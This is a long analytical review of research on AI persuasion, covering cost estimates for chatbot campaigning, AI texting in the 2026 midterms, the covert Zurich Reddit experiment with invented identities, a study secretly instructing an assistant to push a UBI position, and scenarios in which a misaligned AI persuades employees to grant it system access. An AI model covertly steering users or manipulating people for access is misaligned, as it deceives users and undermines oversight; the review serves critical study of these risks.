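In the first experiment, run in December 2024, the researchers tried to win support for the same policy on college tuition for immigrants as in their 2026 paper. Some participants watched a three-minute video of a teacher describing able students who could not afford college. Others talked to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which introduced itself either as an AI or as a teacher called Nicole. On an index of three five-point immigration questions, the chatbot moved people by 0.36 points and the video by 0.35. Five weeks later the effects were 0.21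 and 0.20. Posing as a human made no detectable difference.

A three-minute film is longer than most campaign advertisements, so in March 2025 the researchers ran a second experiment with videos of 30 to 60 seconds and a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On tuition, the chatbot raised support for its side by 20.3 percentage points and the videos by 19.1. The figures were 12.5 and 9.7 points on the minimum wage, and 6.0 and 9.8 on which toilets transgender people may use. Averaged over the three issues, the chatbot and the videos had about the same effect.

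The instructions for these chatbots drew on training materials for human canvassers and limited each reply to 60 words. In both experiments, the chatbot typically wrote fewer than 300 words per conversation. The newer chatbots in Chen and colleagues' 2026 paper, which found that chatbots had overtaken advertisements, wrote more than 600. Some of the apparent growth in capability between the two papers may therefore come from letting the chatbot write more.

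Because the advertisement and the chatbot were about equally persuasive, the comparison in the 2025 paper depended on the cost of getting people to watch one or talk to the other. For the advertisement, the researchers started with its estimated effect in the survey after about a month, which was 5 percentage points. To estimate how much of that effect would survive outside a survey, they asked 12 academics and campaign professionals what share would remain a day after someone saw the video as an unskippable YouTube advertisement. The answers ranged from 1 to 60 per cent, with a median of 14 per cent. The researchers used the lowest answer, 1 per cent, citing the tiny effects in Kalla and Broockman's review and experts' tendency to overrate persuasion.

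One per cent of 5 points is 0.05 points, or one extra supporter for every 2,000 views. Campaign professionals put the price of 1,000 views at $50 in the 2024 election, which is 5 cents a view. The cost per persuaded voter is then:

*$0.05 ÷ 0.0005 = $100*

For the chatbot, the researchers paid for real conversations. They spent $199.74 on advertisements on Meta's networks, which reached 14,523 accounts and produced 650 clicks. Only 55 people typed anything to the chatbot. Adding 5 cents for running the model, each conversation cost $3.68. The researchers assumed that each had the full 5-point effect, so one conversation in 20 would produce a new supporter:

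*$3.68 ÷ 0.05 = $74*

They then offered people a dollar to take part, which reduced the cost per conversation to $2.64 and the cost per persuaded voter to $53. Most of those who accepted did not really take part, and 59 per cent said nothing to the chatbot. Recruiting through Prolific was cheapest, at $2.39 per conversation and $48 per persuaded voter. *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) gives the cost per persuaded voter in the published version as $48 to $75.

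Prolific, the cheapest source, had only about 110,000 active users in the United States, so a campaign that talked to every one of them would gain about 5,500 supporters. The researchers estimated that showing the paid offer to 130 million Americans on Meta would lead to 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 new supporters. A month of YouTube advertising would reach about 42 million people and win 21,000 supporters.

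The chatbot's apparent price advantage depends mainly on the assumption that only 1 per cent of the advertisement's effect survives. With an effect of 5 points and a price of 5 cents a view, the advertisement costs $1 divided by the surviving share. If 2 per cent survives, the cost is $50, about the same as the cheapest chatbot. If 14 per cent survives, as the median expert thought, it is about $7. The table shows how changing one or two assumptions affects the comparison.

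| Assumptions | Advertisement, cost per persuaded voter | Chatbot with unpaid Meta recruits, cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|
| As in the paper | $100 | $74 |
| 1,000 views cost $8.10, the top of Google's own price range | $16 | $74 |
| The chatbot is half as persuasive again | $100 | $49 |
| 14 per cent of the advertisement's effect survives | $7 | $74 |
| 14 per cent of both effects survives | $7 | $526 |

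The last row probably discounts the chatbot's effect too heavily. Much of the discount for advertisements accounts for people who look away while the video plays, whereas the chatbot's costs already count only people who typed something. But applying no discount, as the paper does, is too generous. A single typed statement counted as a conversation, and the 5-point effect came from Prolific users, who seemed more willing to engage than people recruited through Meta. Requiring two statements instead of one would raise the cost of the paid recruits from $53 to about $73.

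The 5-point estimate is uncertain. The paper describes it as the effect on support for lower tuition fees, but its supplementary results show about 7 points on that question and about 5 as the average of the three immigration questions. Using 7 would make both methods almost a third cheaper and leave their relative cost unchanged. A "persuaded voter" here is someone who newly supports a tuition policy about a month later. The researchers did not measure votes, and the 49 field experiments suggest that changing a vote would cost far more.

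Simon cites the $48–75 range as a sign that persuasion has become very cheap. The calculation doesn't establish that chatbots are cheaper than advertisements, because replacing the most pessimistic expert's guess with the median one reverses the result. The reversal strengthens the sceptics' case because the costs depend heavily on assumptions about attention. Plausible changes in those assumptions alter the costs by a factor of seven or more, while making the chatbot 50% more persuasive, roughly its lead over the immigration video in the 2026 paper, lowers its cost by only a third.

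### AI texting in the 2026 midterms

Before the 2026 midterm elections, American campaigns were using AI to text with voters, in a setup similar to the recruitment trial. According to NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?*, a person almost always writes and sends the first message, and the AI takes over when the voter replies. One supplier, Convos, worked with 10 campaigns in 2025 and had signed up about 50 by July 2026.

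The best-documented case is the Wisconsin Supreme Court election in April. A group supporting the liberal judge Chris Taylor used Convos to text people it had identified as undecided, inviting them to question a virtual assistant about her record. *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (Wisconsin Public Radio, 2026) reports that, by the group's count, more than 1.1 million people received the texts and just over 10,000 replied. That is about 0.9 per cent, the same as the share of Meta users who wrote at least two statements after seeing Chen and colleagues' paid offer.

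Other figures are a little higher. Marty Santalucia, a partner at the texting firm Vector Political, told NPR that 5 to 10 per cent of people reply, and that 10 to 20 per cent of those exchange ten or more texts. His totals suggest a lower rate, with 20,000 to 30,000 conversations from 2.5 million messages, though one person may receive several messages. Tadepalli gives a reply rate of 1.7 per cent for one midterm campaign and says that 10 to 20 per cent of those who replied stayed for an hour or more. If Santalucia's higher figures are right, between 0.5 and 2 per cent of the people texted had conversations at all similar to those in the experiments.

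In *Efficacy of Text Messaging in Activating Hard-to-Reach Voters*, Sweeney and Visnaw tested a single ordinary text message asking inactive voters to update their registration. It raised the share who did so from 9 to at least 10 per cent in Rhode Island and from 4 to 5 per cent in Ohio. Reminding people to fill in a form is easier than changing their politics. Still, if only 0.9 per cent of people reply to a chatbot, it would have to persuade every one of them to have a similar effect.

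These reply rates don't measure whether anybody changed their mind, and persuasion was not always the aim. The chatbots in CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) record what voters care about and only in some cases try to change their views. Santalucia likewise described his product as a way of listening to voters. People who reply may also be unusual. Some will already be supporters, and others will want to complain, since many Americans receive several political texts a day and resent them.

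### Would anyone have noticed a large effect?

Tadepalli argues that if AI were as persuasive in the world as in the experiments, the results would be visible by now. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements in the midterms. Republicans did about 90 per cent of that spending and lost badly. He reasons that if the advertisements had changed minds late in the race, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted. Instead, polls in key races underestimated Democrats by about four points.

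This is weak evidence about chatbots, because the advertisements were videos made with AI and the experiments with the largest effects tested conversation. The polling error also doesn't measure persuasion. People who changed their minds before the last polls would already have told the pollsters, so only later changes of mind could contribute to the error. A wrong guess about who would vote could also cause it. Republicans might also have lost by more without the advertisements. For the same reasons, a four-point error in the other direction would not have shown that AI persuasion worked.

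A large effect could have gone unnoticed in Wisconsin. If each of the 10,000 conversations had been as effective as those in the Canadian and Polish experiments, where about 10 per cent of people who preferred someone else switched to the chatbot's candidate, the texts would have won Taylor about 1,000 votes. She won so easily that the result would have looked much the same whether the chatbot was very persuasive or useless.

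If few people reply to a campaign's messages, the effect on votes would be hard to detect even in a large randomised trial. Suppose a campaign texts half of its target voters, 1 per cent of them reply, and a tenth of those change their vote. The two halves will then differ by 0.1 percentage points. In a close race, researchers would have to interview nearly 8 million people to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference. In *Dynamic Persuasion*, Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) similarly concluded that an experiment would need an unrealistic number of participants to detect the accumulated effect of repeated exposure to partisan media.

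A trial of the conversation alone would be much easier. The campaign could text everyone and randomize those who reply between a chatbot that argues for the candidate and one that only answers practical questions about voting. Detecting a 10-point difference would take about 800 people. Enough people replied in Wisconsin for this, even if only one in ten had answered a follow-up survey. The trial would estimate the effect among people who chose to talk, which neither the election result nor a Prolific experiment can do.

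Campaigns have the skill and the motive to run persuasion experiments. *How experiments help campaigns persuade voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed 146 experiments that American campaigns conducted in 2018 and 2020 through Swayable, a testing platform, covering 617 advertisements and more than 500,000 respondents. But a campaign that finds something effective has little reason to tell its opponents. Santalucia told NPR that his clients keep quiet partly to protect their "secret sauce" and partly because they don't know how the public will react. The lack of public reports of successful AI persuasion is therefore weaker evidence that it doesn't work than it would be if campaigns published their results.

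The evidence from covert propaganda has a similar limit. Tadepalli points to OpenAI's first report, in 2024, on the use of its models in foreign influence operations. None of the five operations scored above 2 on the Breakout Scale, a six-point measure of how far an operation spreads beyond its own accounts. Some used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. This supports the claim that attention is scarce, but it is little evidence of how persuasive the messages would have been with an audience. OpenAI could also report only the operations it caught.

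Large effects on a large audience would be hard to miss. If a third of voters had talked to chatbots from one side and a tenth of those had changed their vote, that side would have gained more than three percentage points, and someone would probably have found the cause. The absence of anything like this is good evidence that campaigns had not achieved mass persuasion with chatbots by November 2026, but only weak evidence against the effects measured in experiments among people who listen, because so few people outside the experiments had comparable conversations with a campaign's chatbot.

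The argument from scarce attention applies to persuaders who have to find an audience. The major chatbots already had an estimated 121 million daily users in March 2025, according to Chen and colleagues, who expected the risk to grow with use. Their 2026 paper describes the danger of a malicious actor gaining control of an assistant that people already consult about politics. Unlike a campaign that buys advertisements, such an actor would not need to pay $3.68 for each conversation, though Velez and colleagues suggest that opportunities to persuade may be scarce on such an assistant too.

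## The view that the experiments understate what a determined persuader could do

Persuasion researchers must obtain consent and avoid serious harm, and they usually explain the study to participants afterwards. A fraudster or a hostile government would ignore these rules. Researchers' chatbots can't threaten anyone, pose as a participant's relative, or spend six months winning someone's confidence before asking for a favour. A determined persuader could use all of these tactics as well as every technique that worked in an experiment. On this view, an experiment measures the minimum influence the same model could have if someone misused it.

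This view is sound with regard to technique, because a persuader with more techniques to choose from can do at least as well as one with fewer. But experiments also pay participants for their attention and leave out opposing voices, so their results are at most a lower bound on the effect per attentive person.

Much of the case for treating the experimental results as a lower bound comes from Linch (2026), who writes for the research organisation Forethought. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* points out that academic studies lag behind the models, and that before June 2026 they had tested only models from 2024 and 2025. Practical and ethical constraints also stop researchers from getting the most out of the models they test.

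Even so, in the same article Linch judges AI to be less persuasive in the real world than the laboratory results suggest, somewhere between the median person and the median professional, such as a salesperson or diplomat. Linch reaches this estimate by giving more weight to the apparent lack of real-world effects than to the experiments. In *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, Linch (2026) keeps that estimate for the real world but ranks AI higher in the laboratory, between professionals and the best humans. One reason for the lower real-world estimate is that people in persuasion-heavy jobs seem to use AI about as much as other office workers, and much less than software engineers.

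Linch can hold both views because the articles define persuasion to include much more than arguing by text, such as building relationships, starting movements and tricking people into giving up money or access. An AI could out-argue a champion debater and still be mediocre at all of these. In that case, the experiments would give a lower bound on its skill at arguing by text but overstate its broader ability to persuade.

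### A covert test on Reddit

The best-known test without the usual restrictions took place on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million members. People post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to anyone whose reply changes their view. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich secretly joined these discussions using AI-powered accounts. They describe the results in an extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025).

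The researchers' software skipped posts that required knowledge of events after 2023 and randomly assigned the others to one of three kinds of reply. For generic replies, the models saw only the post. For personalised replies, another model first guessed the author's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their last 100 posts and comments. The third kind came from a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on comments that had earned deltas. For each post, the system drafted 16 replies, a model chose the best in a knockout tournament, and one of the accounts posted it.

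| Type of reply | Share earning a delta | Percentile among regular users | Percentile among expert users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 18.0% | 99.4 | 98.2 |
| Generic | 16.8% | 98.7 | 96.5 |
| Trained on past successes | 9.0% | 88.9 | 75.4 |
| Human baseline | 2.7% | – | – |

The human baseline is the success rate of ordinary users' comments rather than that of a randomised control group. Those users chose which posts to answer, and some presumably put in little effort. The AI accounts also replied quickly, but the researchers found that adjusting for speed did not change the conclusion.

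A larger problem is that the accounts commented on 1,061 posts, but the analysis covers only the 478 that nobody later deleted. If people who received a convincing reply were less likely to delete their post, the AI's reported success rate is too high. If deletion was equally common in all three groups and none of the deleted posts would have produced a delta, the personalised replies would have succeeded about 8 per cent of the time, still three times the human baseline.

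In some ways this was a more realistic test than any survey experiment, because the participants chose the topic, cared enough to write about it, and received no payment. But they had come to a forum where people ask strangers to change their minds, so the researchers still didn't have to attract an audience. Awarding a delta is also a public courtesy in a community that values open-mindedness, and nobody checked whether the new opinion lasted.

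### The dispute over the test

The forum's moderators said the accounts' invented identities included a rape victim, a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes the information scientist Casey Fiesler, who called the project "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's ban on AI-generated comments, but argued that the subject was important enough to justify it and that disclosure would have made the study impossible. They had read every comment before posting it to check that it was harmless.

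The university's ethics committee had seen the plan in April 2024 and called it "exceptionally challenging". Swissinfo reports that the committee advised the researchers to inform participants as much as possible and to comply fully with the platform's rules. Retraction Watch later found that the researchers had not followed the committee's recommendations.

When the moderators complained, the university gave the principal investigator a formal warning but declined to block publication, saying the risks were minimal and the findings important. Reddit banned the accounts and, according to 404 Media, prepared formal legal demands against the university and the researchers. The researchers then decided not to publish, so the only public results are those in the abstract, and outsiders can't check the points about deleted posts or the human baseline.

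### Two percentiles that measure different things

OpenAI had already tested its models on posts from the same forum without contacting anyone there. For its *o1 system card* (2024), a safety report on the o1 model, the company collected old posts and human replies that had proved persuasive. Models wrote replies to the same posts, and paid evaluators rated the persuasiveness of the human and AI replies from 1 to 5. GPT-4o, o1 and two related models all scored between about the 80th and 90th percentiles.

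Linch takes the gap between GPT-4o's result in OpenAI's test, about the 78th percentile, and the 98th percentile in Zurich as some evidence that ordinary tests fail to draw out what a model can do. The two percentiles measure different things, so they don't support that comparison. OpenAI's is the probability that a randomly chosen AI reply gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen human reply. Zurich's is the share of regular users, people with at least 30 comments in the previous year, whose success rate was lower than the AI's average.

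Applying OpenAI's definition to the Zurich data shows how much this matters. Count a reply that earned a delta as better than one that didn't, and split ties evenly. The probability that a personalised AI reply beats a human one is then:

*0.5 + (0.180 − 0.027) ÷ 2 ≈ 0.58*

The same replies are therefore at the 99th percentile by one definition and the 58th by the other. The 58th is low because about 80 per cent of the pairs are ties, mostly between two replies that failed to persuade. OpenAI's test used a five-point rating, which produces fewer ties, so the lower percentile doesn't mean that AI did worse on Reddit than in that test.

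The tests differed in almost every other way. OpenAI's evaluators judged arguments about somebody else's opinion, whereas on Reddit the person who held the opinion decided whether an argument had changed their mind. OpenAI compared its models with replies that had already succeeded, a harder standard than the average comment. The Zurich system used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B as well as GPT-4o, and posted only the best of 16 drafts.

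### What lying and training add

Linch thinks the Zurich test is more realistic because it was "unethical and unfair", since anyone using AI to seize power would also lie. But the researchers had no comparison group of accounts that told the truth about themselves, so the test can't show whether the invented identities helped.

Other experiments give little sign that lying helps. Posing as a teacher did not make a chatbot more persuasive in Chen and colleagues' 2025 study, and neither did making things up in the British study. The UK AI Security Institute suggests that the most persuasive models in the British study may have made more false claims as a by-product of making many claims, because they ran out of reliable facts.

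None of these lies resembles a fraudster's claim to be someone's daughter in trouble, and researchers can hardly test that kind of lie on unsuspecting people. OpenAI has used a second AI as the victim instead. The *o3-mini system card* reports that a version of o3-mini without safety measures, playing a con artist, got GPT-4o to hand over money in 79 per cent of conversations, but only 9 per cent of the total available. GPT-4o's handling of imaginary money is a poor guide to how people would behave.

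There is better evidence that newer or specially trained models could persuade more effectively than published results show, because persuasion-focused post-training produced gains in the British study. But the effect depends on the kind of training. The Zurich model trained on successful comments earned deltas about half as often as the generic system, although the generic system also drew on other companies' models. Training by imitation also failed in the British study.

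### Trust built over time

Single-session experiments also miss any feelings people develop toward an AI they talk to every day. In *Artificial Influence* (2023), Burtell and Woodside warned that increasingly human-like systems might form ongoing relationships with users and become more persuasive as a result.

In *Tailored to you*, Google DeepMind researchers followed part of this process for five days (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026). They asked people recruited through Prolific to talk with a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day, on topics such as setting boundaries. Each person was randomly assigned to one of three versions of the chatbot. One received summaries of the person's earlier conversations, another received a profile based on a long questionnaire, and the third had no personal information. The analysis covers the 992 people who completed all five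 days.

In all three groups, people felt closer to the chatbot with each session, described their conversations as more intimate, and became more willing to take its advice. Closeness rose by 0.19 standard deviations per session and willingness to take advice by 0.08. These figures are larger than they would be in most persuasion studies because the researchers divided by the variation left after accounting for stable differences between people, which is smaller than the ordinary spread of answers.

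Personalisation did not make people feel closer to the chatbot. After the first session, people with a personalised version were less willing to take its advice than people with the unpersonalised one, by 0.35 standard deviations in the memory group and 0.41 in the questionnaire group. The questionnaire group's gap had roughly halved by the last day. The researchers suggest that a chatbot that seems to know too much may feel intrusive, but that can't explain the memory group's result, because its chatbot had nothing to remember on the first day. A likelier cause, mentioned in a footnote, is that both personalised versions had different instructions from the unpersonalised one.

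At the end, the chatbot suggested unusual uses for a household object, some of them impossible, and participants decided which to accept. Those with a personalised chatbot accepted no more of the impossible ideas than the others did. The memory group accepted slightly more of the plausible ones, but this result was exploratory, and the researchers did not correct it for the number of tests they ran.

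This is some evidence that repeated contact increases people's openness to an AI's advice, which a patient persuader could exploit. But the chatbots weren't trying to move anyone towards a particular view, so it isn't evidence that the persuader would succeed. Every participant also had the same number of sessions, so part of the rise could come from the changing topics or from getting used to the questions.

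Repeated contact may also make people harder to persuade. *Large language models are more persuasive than incentivized human persuaders* raises the possibility that a model's influence "may wane with prolonged interaction" as people become familiar with it. In *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*, Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026) had 770 people talk repeatedly to one of four models about subjects such as climate change and misinformation. They concluded that the models could persuade only those who were psychologically susceptible. More sessions may therefore do little to persuade people who aren't susceptible to begin with.

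### Influence over a few people

Most of the experiments report an average change across hundreds or thousands of participants. That average is useful for questions about mass influence, where a small shift in many people's opinions can decide an election. It matters less for targeted influence, such as persuading a finance clerk to approve a payment or an engineer to share a password, because one success may be enough.

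Suppose an AI approaches 20 employees who could each give it access to a system, and each has a 5 per cent chance of agreeing. If their decisions are independent, the probability that at least one agrees is:

*1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64*

If an AI needs only one of 20 employees to let it in, an average effect of 5 percentage points, which would be modest in a political experiment, gives it nearly a two-in-three chance. The calculation favors the attacker because it ignores the possibility that the first employee to refuse might warn the other 19. But it shows why a persuader with a few well-chosen targets can succeed even if each attempt will probably fail. If Carrillo and colleagues are right that only some people are susceptible, being able to identify them would improve the persuader's chances further.

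Scarce attention is also less of an obstacle for an AI that already advises an official, because it doesn't need to find an audience. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that people will have strong incentives to believe such an adviser, because trusting it will usually serve them well. The danger would then be that they fail to notice occasional bad advice, which is quite different from being persuaded by an unfamiliar chatbot in an experiment on Prolific.

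Binder (2026), in *Persuasion as Market Making*, argues that an AI could gain this kind of influence without lying. His example is Lyndon Johnson, who as Democratic leader in the US Senate learned what each senator wanted and arranged trades among them. Johnson treated all 203 committee seats as open to trade, giving senators seats they valued more and gaining influence in return. An AI that understood what many more people wanted could find more such deals, and each person would have good reason to accept. Binder calls this rational persuasion a "lower bound" on how persuasive an AI could be.

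That lower bound comes from an argument about future systems, and no chatbot experiment has measured anything like it. Johnson also held an office that let him deliver what he promised, whereas an AI would need people to give it comparable access. Binder acknowledges that competing AIs might make better offers and limit what any one of them gains.

In a reply to *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive*, one writer asks what catastrophic thing an AI could talk people into that human advisers could not. The writer prefers to frame the problem as how to build trustworthy AI advisers for a time when people can no longer follow events well enough to check the advice. If that is the problem, an experiment that measures how far a chatbot shifts opinions would miss the main danger, because an adviser people already trust may not need to be especially persuasive.

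## What happened when a persuasive chatbot was put into everyday use

Velez and colleagues built a chatbot assistant and had people use it for about three months, because a single session can't test the influence of an assistant that people trust. They wanted to know how much a company could sway users by secretly instructing its assistant to subtly favour one side of an issue. There had already been one crude example in May 2025, when Grok, xAI's chatbot, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments.

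### The assistant and its users

In the summer of 2026, the researchers emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota and enrolled 4,423, fewer than one in a thousand. The assistant looked and worked much like ChatGPT or Claude, with web search, file uploads and a voice mode. It ran on DeepSeek V3.2, a Chinese model, and users could switch to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. People who already used another chatbot could bring over a document describing their preferences, so that the new assistant was personalized from the start.

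For the first four weeks, the researchers paid participants small sums to use the assistant for tasks such as planning a trip or checking a political claim. They had not yet given it any instructions about universal basic income (UBI), the policy they would later have it argue about. Average trust in the assistant rose slightly over this period, from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale.

On 4 August the researchers randomly divided 3,160 active participants into three groups. For the next eight weeks, 1,422 people had an assistant secretly instructed to argue against their existing view of UBI. Another 1,106 kept the unmodified assistant. The remaining 632 also kept it, but in the final survey they had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view. The other two groups chatted about autumn instead. Participants in all three groups earned $4 for each week in which they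 had at least ten conversations with the assistant.

Under the secret instruction, the assistant had to wait until a conversation touched on jobs, money, taxes, automation, poverty or welfare. It could then add one or two sentences for or against UBI, at most once per conversation. If no natural opening came, it was not to mention UBI. The researchers chose UBI partly to make persuasion easy. American politicians rarely discuss it, so few people have firm opinions, and it is relevant to everyday worries about work. An AI company might also plausibly want to promote it, since a non-profit chaired by OpenAI's Sam Altman has studied it as a response to unemployment caused by AI.

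About 81 per cent of each group answered the final survey. Eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved opinion on an index of three questions by 0.034 standard deviations towards the side the assistant argued for (95 per cent confidence interval: roughly zero to 0.069). One overt conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations. When the researchers treated a question about paying every adult $1,500 a month as a yes-or-no vote, the stealth assistant raised support for its side by 1 percentage point, and the overt conversation raised it by 21 points.

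One of the three questions also appeared in every weekly survey. None of the seven surveys showed a detectable effect, and the estimates did not grow over time. This counts against the idea that many small effects accumulate, although a large share of participants had read nothing about UBI until the last three weeks.

### How seldom an opening arose

The researchers had expected nearly everyone in the stealth group to see UBI mentioned, but after five weeks only a third had. They then changed the product for all three groups. From 9 September, each user's daily news digest opened with a story about the economy, and from 16 September, the home page suggested economic and financial topics to talk about. By the end, 60 per cent of the stealth group had seen at least one mention of UBI. The researchers estimate that reaching this share without the changes would have taken 11 more weeks.

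Every group got the same changes, so the comparison between them is still fair. But the result applies to an assistant that its makers redesigned halfway through to bring up economics. At the earlier pace, only about 40 per cent of people would have encountered UBI by the end of the eight weeks, and the average effect would probably have been even smaller.

Estimates of exposure based on the researchers' pre-launch tests would have been seven to nine times too high. In these tests, the researchers replayed opening messages from participants' real conversations to the assistant with its secret instruction switched on. The assistant raised UBI in 30 per cent of these conversations when told to argue for the policy and in 23 per cent when told to argue against it, compared with about 3.4 per cent in live use. Part of the difference may come from the early weeks' paid tasks, some of which involved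 looking up economic data.

The assistant would have had even fewer opportunities to persuade users on most political subjects. Economic problems came up in 1.8 per cent of conversations on the platform, and everyday matters of money and work in 4.5 per cent. The war in Iran came up in 0.7 per cent, immigration in 0.3 per cent and abortion in 0.04 per cent.

### Why rarity explains only part of the gap

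To check whether the stealth assistant failed because it rarely had a chance to discuss UBI, Velez and colleagues estimated its effect among the people it reached. They counted people as reached only if they had at least one conversation in which the assistant argued its assigned side, because some mentions of UBI were too hedged to count. Being in the stealth group raised the share of people reached by 51 percentage points, which gives an effect among them of 0.068 SD.

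The stealth effect was about a tenth of the overt one, and that ratio splits into two factors:

*0.034 ÷ 0.36 ≈ 0.51 × (0.068 ÷ 0.36) ≈ 0.51 × 0.19*

Limited exposure cut the effect roughly in half. If the people reached had moved as much as those in the overt conversation, the average for the stealth group would have been 0.18 SD (0.51 × 0.36). They moved less, so the actual average was less than a fifth of that. Even if the assistant had reached everyone with the same weak message, the effect would have been only 0.068 SD.

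Sampling error cannot explain this gap. The upper bound of the confidence interval for the effect among those reached is 0.136 SD, less than half the lower bound of 0.305 SD for the overt conversation. The estimate assumes that the secret instruction affected opinions only through conversations that argued the assigned side. If the hedged mentions also persuaded people, the true effect of a persuasive conversation was smaller than 0.068 SD.

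Velez and colleagues also tested whether more persuasive conversations had a larger effect. They used each participant's conversations from the first four weeks to predict how often the assistant would have an opportunity to persuade them. The third of participants with the most predicted opportunities went on to average 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest, but they were no more persuaded. This is only weak evidence that extra conversations had no effect, because if every persuasive conversation had added the same amount, the two groups would have differed by about 0.03 SD, which is too little to detect with about 850 people in each.

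Another comparison suggests that the quality of the message mattered a good deal. The assistant argued more readily for UBI than against it, and its arguments against the policy often began by acknowledging the benefits. Opponents of UBI, who heard arguments in favour, moved by 0.057 SD, about a quarter of the 0.22 SD that opponents moved in the overt conversation. Supporters, who heard the more hesitant arguments against, moved by 0.022 SD, about a twentieth of the 0.42 SD that supporters moved in the overt conversation. The researchers made this comparison after seeing the data, and the estimates are imprecise. Even so, the overall figure of a tenth averages two rather different cases, and a covert persuader with an easier case to make might do better.

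### What else differed between the two treatments

The stealth assistant differed from the overt chatbot in more than its everyday setting. The sentences that named UBI came to a median of 212 words in the overt chat, compared with 54 in a stealth conversation. People who had any persuasive stealth conversations had nearly three on average, so they may have read about 150 words on the subject in total. But these words were scattered over weeks, in answers to questions about something else, and the assistant made its remarks in passing, without responding to what readers thought of them.

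The delay before measurement also differed. People in the overt group answered within minutes of the conversation, whereas someone in the stealth group might have last read about UBI a month earlier. Velez and colleagues separately analysed the 24 per cent of respondents who had a conversation with an opening for UBI in the 24 hours before the final survey. For them, the effect of being in the stealth group was 0.099 SD, and the effect among those reached was 0.14 SD, about two-fifths of the overt effect. With a seven-day window, the effect among those reached fell to 0.087 SD.

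If these figures are right, removing most of the delay would double the effect among those reached, from 0.068 to 0.14 SD, but close only about a quarter of the gap with the overt effect. The figures should be treated with caution because the researchers did not assign people to discuss money the day before the survey, and those who did may differ from the rest. The researchers had planned a direct test, a second survey four weeks after the first to measure how much of the overt effect remained, but they cancelled it because the stealth effect was so small.

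An earlier experiment by Chen and colleagues (2025) provides a rough substitute. Nearly three-fifths of a chatbot's effect on views about immigration remained after five weeks. If the overt effect on UBI faded at the same rate, it would fall to about 0.21 SD, still three times the effect among people the stealth assistant reached.

### Answers that please the researchers

Some of the 0.36 SD may reflect a "demand effect" rather than persuasion. A demand effect occurs when participants guess what a study is about and give the answers they think the researchers want. The overt conversation made the study's purpose easy to guess, because people answered three questions about UBI, talked to a chatbot that disputed their answers, and then saw the same three questions again.

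Participants who talked with the overtly persuasive chatbot noticed what it was doing. They rated it 1.55 SD higher on trying to persuade them and 1.28 SD higher on bias than people who had chatted about autumn rated theirs. On the same questions, ratings of the stealth assistant were only 0.13 and 0.12 SD higher than those of the unmodified assistant. A demand effect would therefore inflate the overt result much more than the stealth result and make the gap between them look too wide.

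These ratings show that people in the overt group could have tried to please the researchers, but they are poor evidence that people did so, because noticing an attempt at persuasion makes some people resist it. Politeness would also have to account for four-fifths of the overt effect to explain the whole gap between it and the 0.068 SD found among those reached. That seems unlikely given the experiment with professional canvassers, in which people who had talked to an AI gave more of their own bonus to charity.

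A better check would be to ask about UBI a few days later, in a separate survey with no visible connection to the chatbot. People would feel much less pressure to please, though some of the real effect would have faded by then.

### A covert chatbot on a subject people had to discuss

Another experiment on the same platform falls between the two treatments. In late July, before the UBI experiment began, Velez and colleagues randomly assigned all 4,423 enrolled participants to one of two versions of the assistant, which behaved differently only when social media came up. One argued that social media is good for mental health, without revealing that it had been told to. The other gave a balanced account. The researchers then paid participants to discuss social media with their assigned version.

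On an index of five questions, people who used the one-sided version ended up 0.17 SD closer to its position. Three weeks later the difference was 0.10 SD, and nine weeks after the researchers removed the instructions it was 0.03 SD and no longer statistically significant. Most of the change came from two questions, as people became less inclined to agree that heavy social media use harms young people's mental health and that scientists consider social media harmful. Their views on banning it for children under 16 hardly changed.

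A demand effect is a less likely explanation here, because both groups discussed the same subject with an assistant that claimed no position. So a chatbot can hide its aim and still have an effect five times as large as the stealth assistant's, if someone else has made people talk about the subject.

| Treatment | How the subject came up | Effect (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| Stealth arguments about UBI, everyone assigned | The assistant waited for an opening | 0.034 |
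| The same, among those reached | The assistant waited for an opening | 0.068 |
| Covert case for social media | The researchers paid people to discuss it | 0.17 |
| Overt conversation about UBI, final survey | The researchers set the topic | 0.36 |
| Overt conversation about UBI, earlier test on Prolific | The researchers set the topic | 0.56 with DeepSeek, 0.82 with Claude |

The social-media test shows that the platform could persuade people covertly, but not that the UBI instruction was as strong as it could have been. Velez and colleagues present the test as a sign that their kind of hidden instruction could work, and that the UBI result was therefore not due to a badly written prompt. But the two instructions were quite different. For UBI, the assistant could add a sentence or two, while for social media it had to make a sustained case, leave out the harms, and steer web searches towards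 favourable studies.

The bottom row of the table comes from a trial run with 1,000 people on Prolific before the launch. In a similar conversation, the voters recruited by email moved by 0.36 SD, between two-fifths and two-thirds as much as the Prolific participants. The two tests may have differed in other ways, but the result is consistent with the suspicion that people on Prolific are easier to persuade than most people.

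### What the users noticed

Users of the stealth assistant were less willing than the control group to recommend it to a friend and less inclined to keep using it, each by 0.113 SD, or about 0.14 points on a five-point scale. Both differences were only just statistically significant, and the researchers treat them as exploratory.

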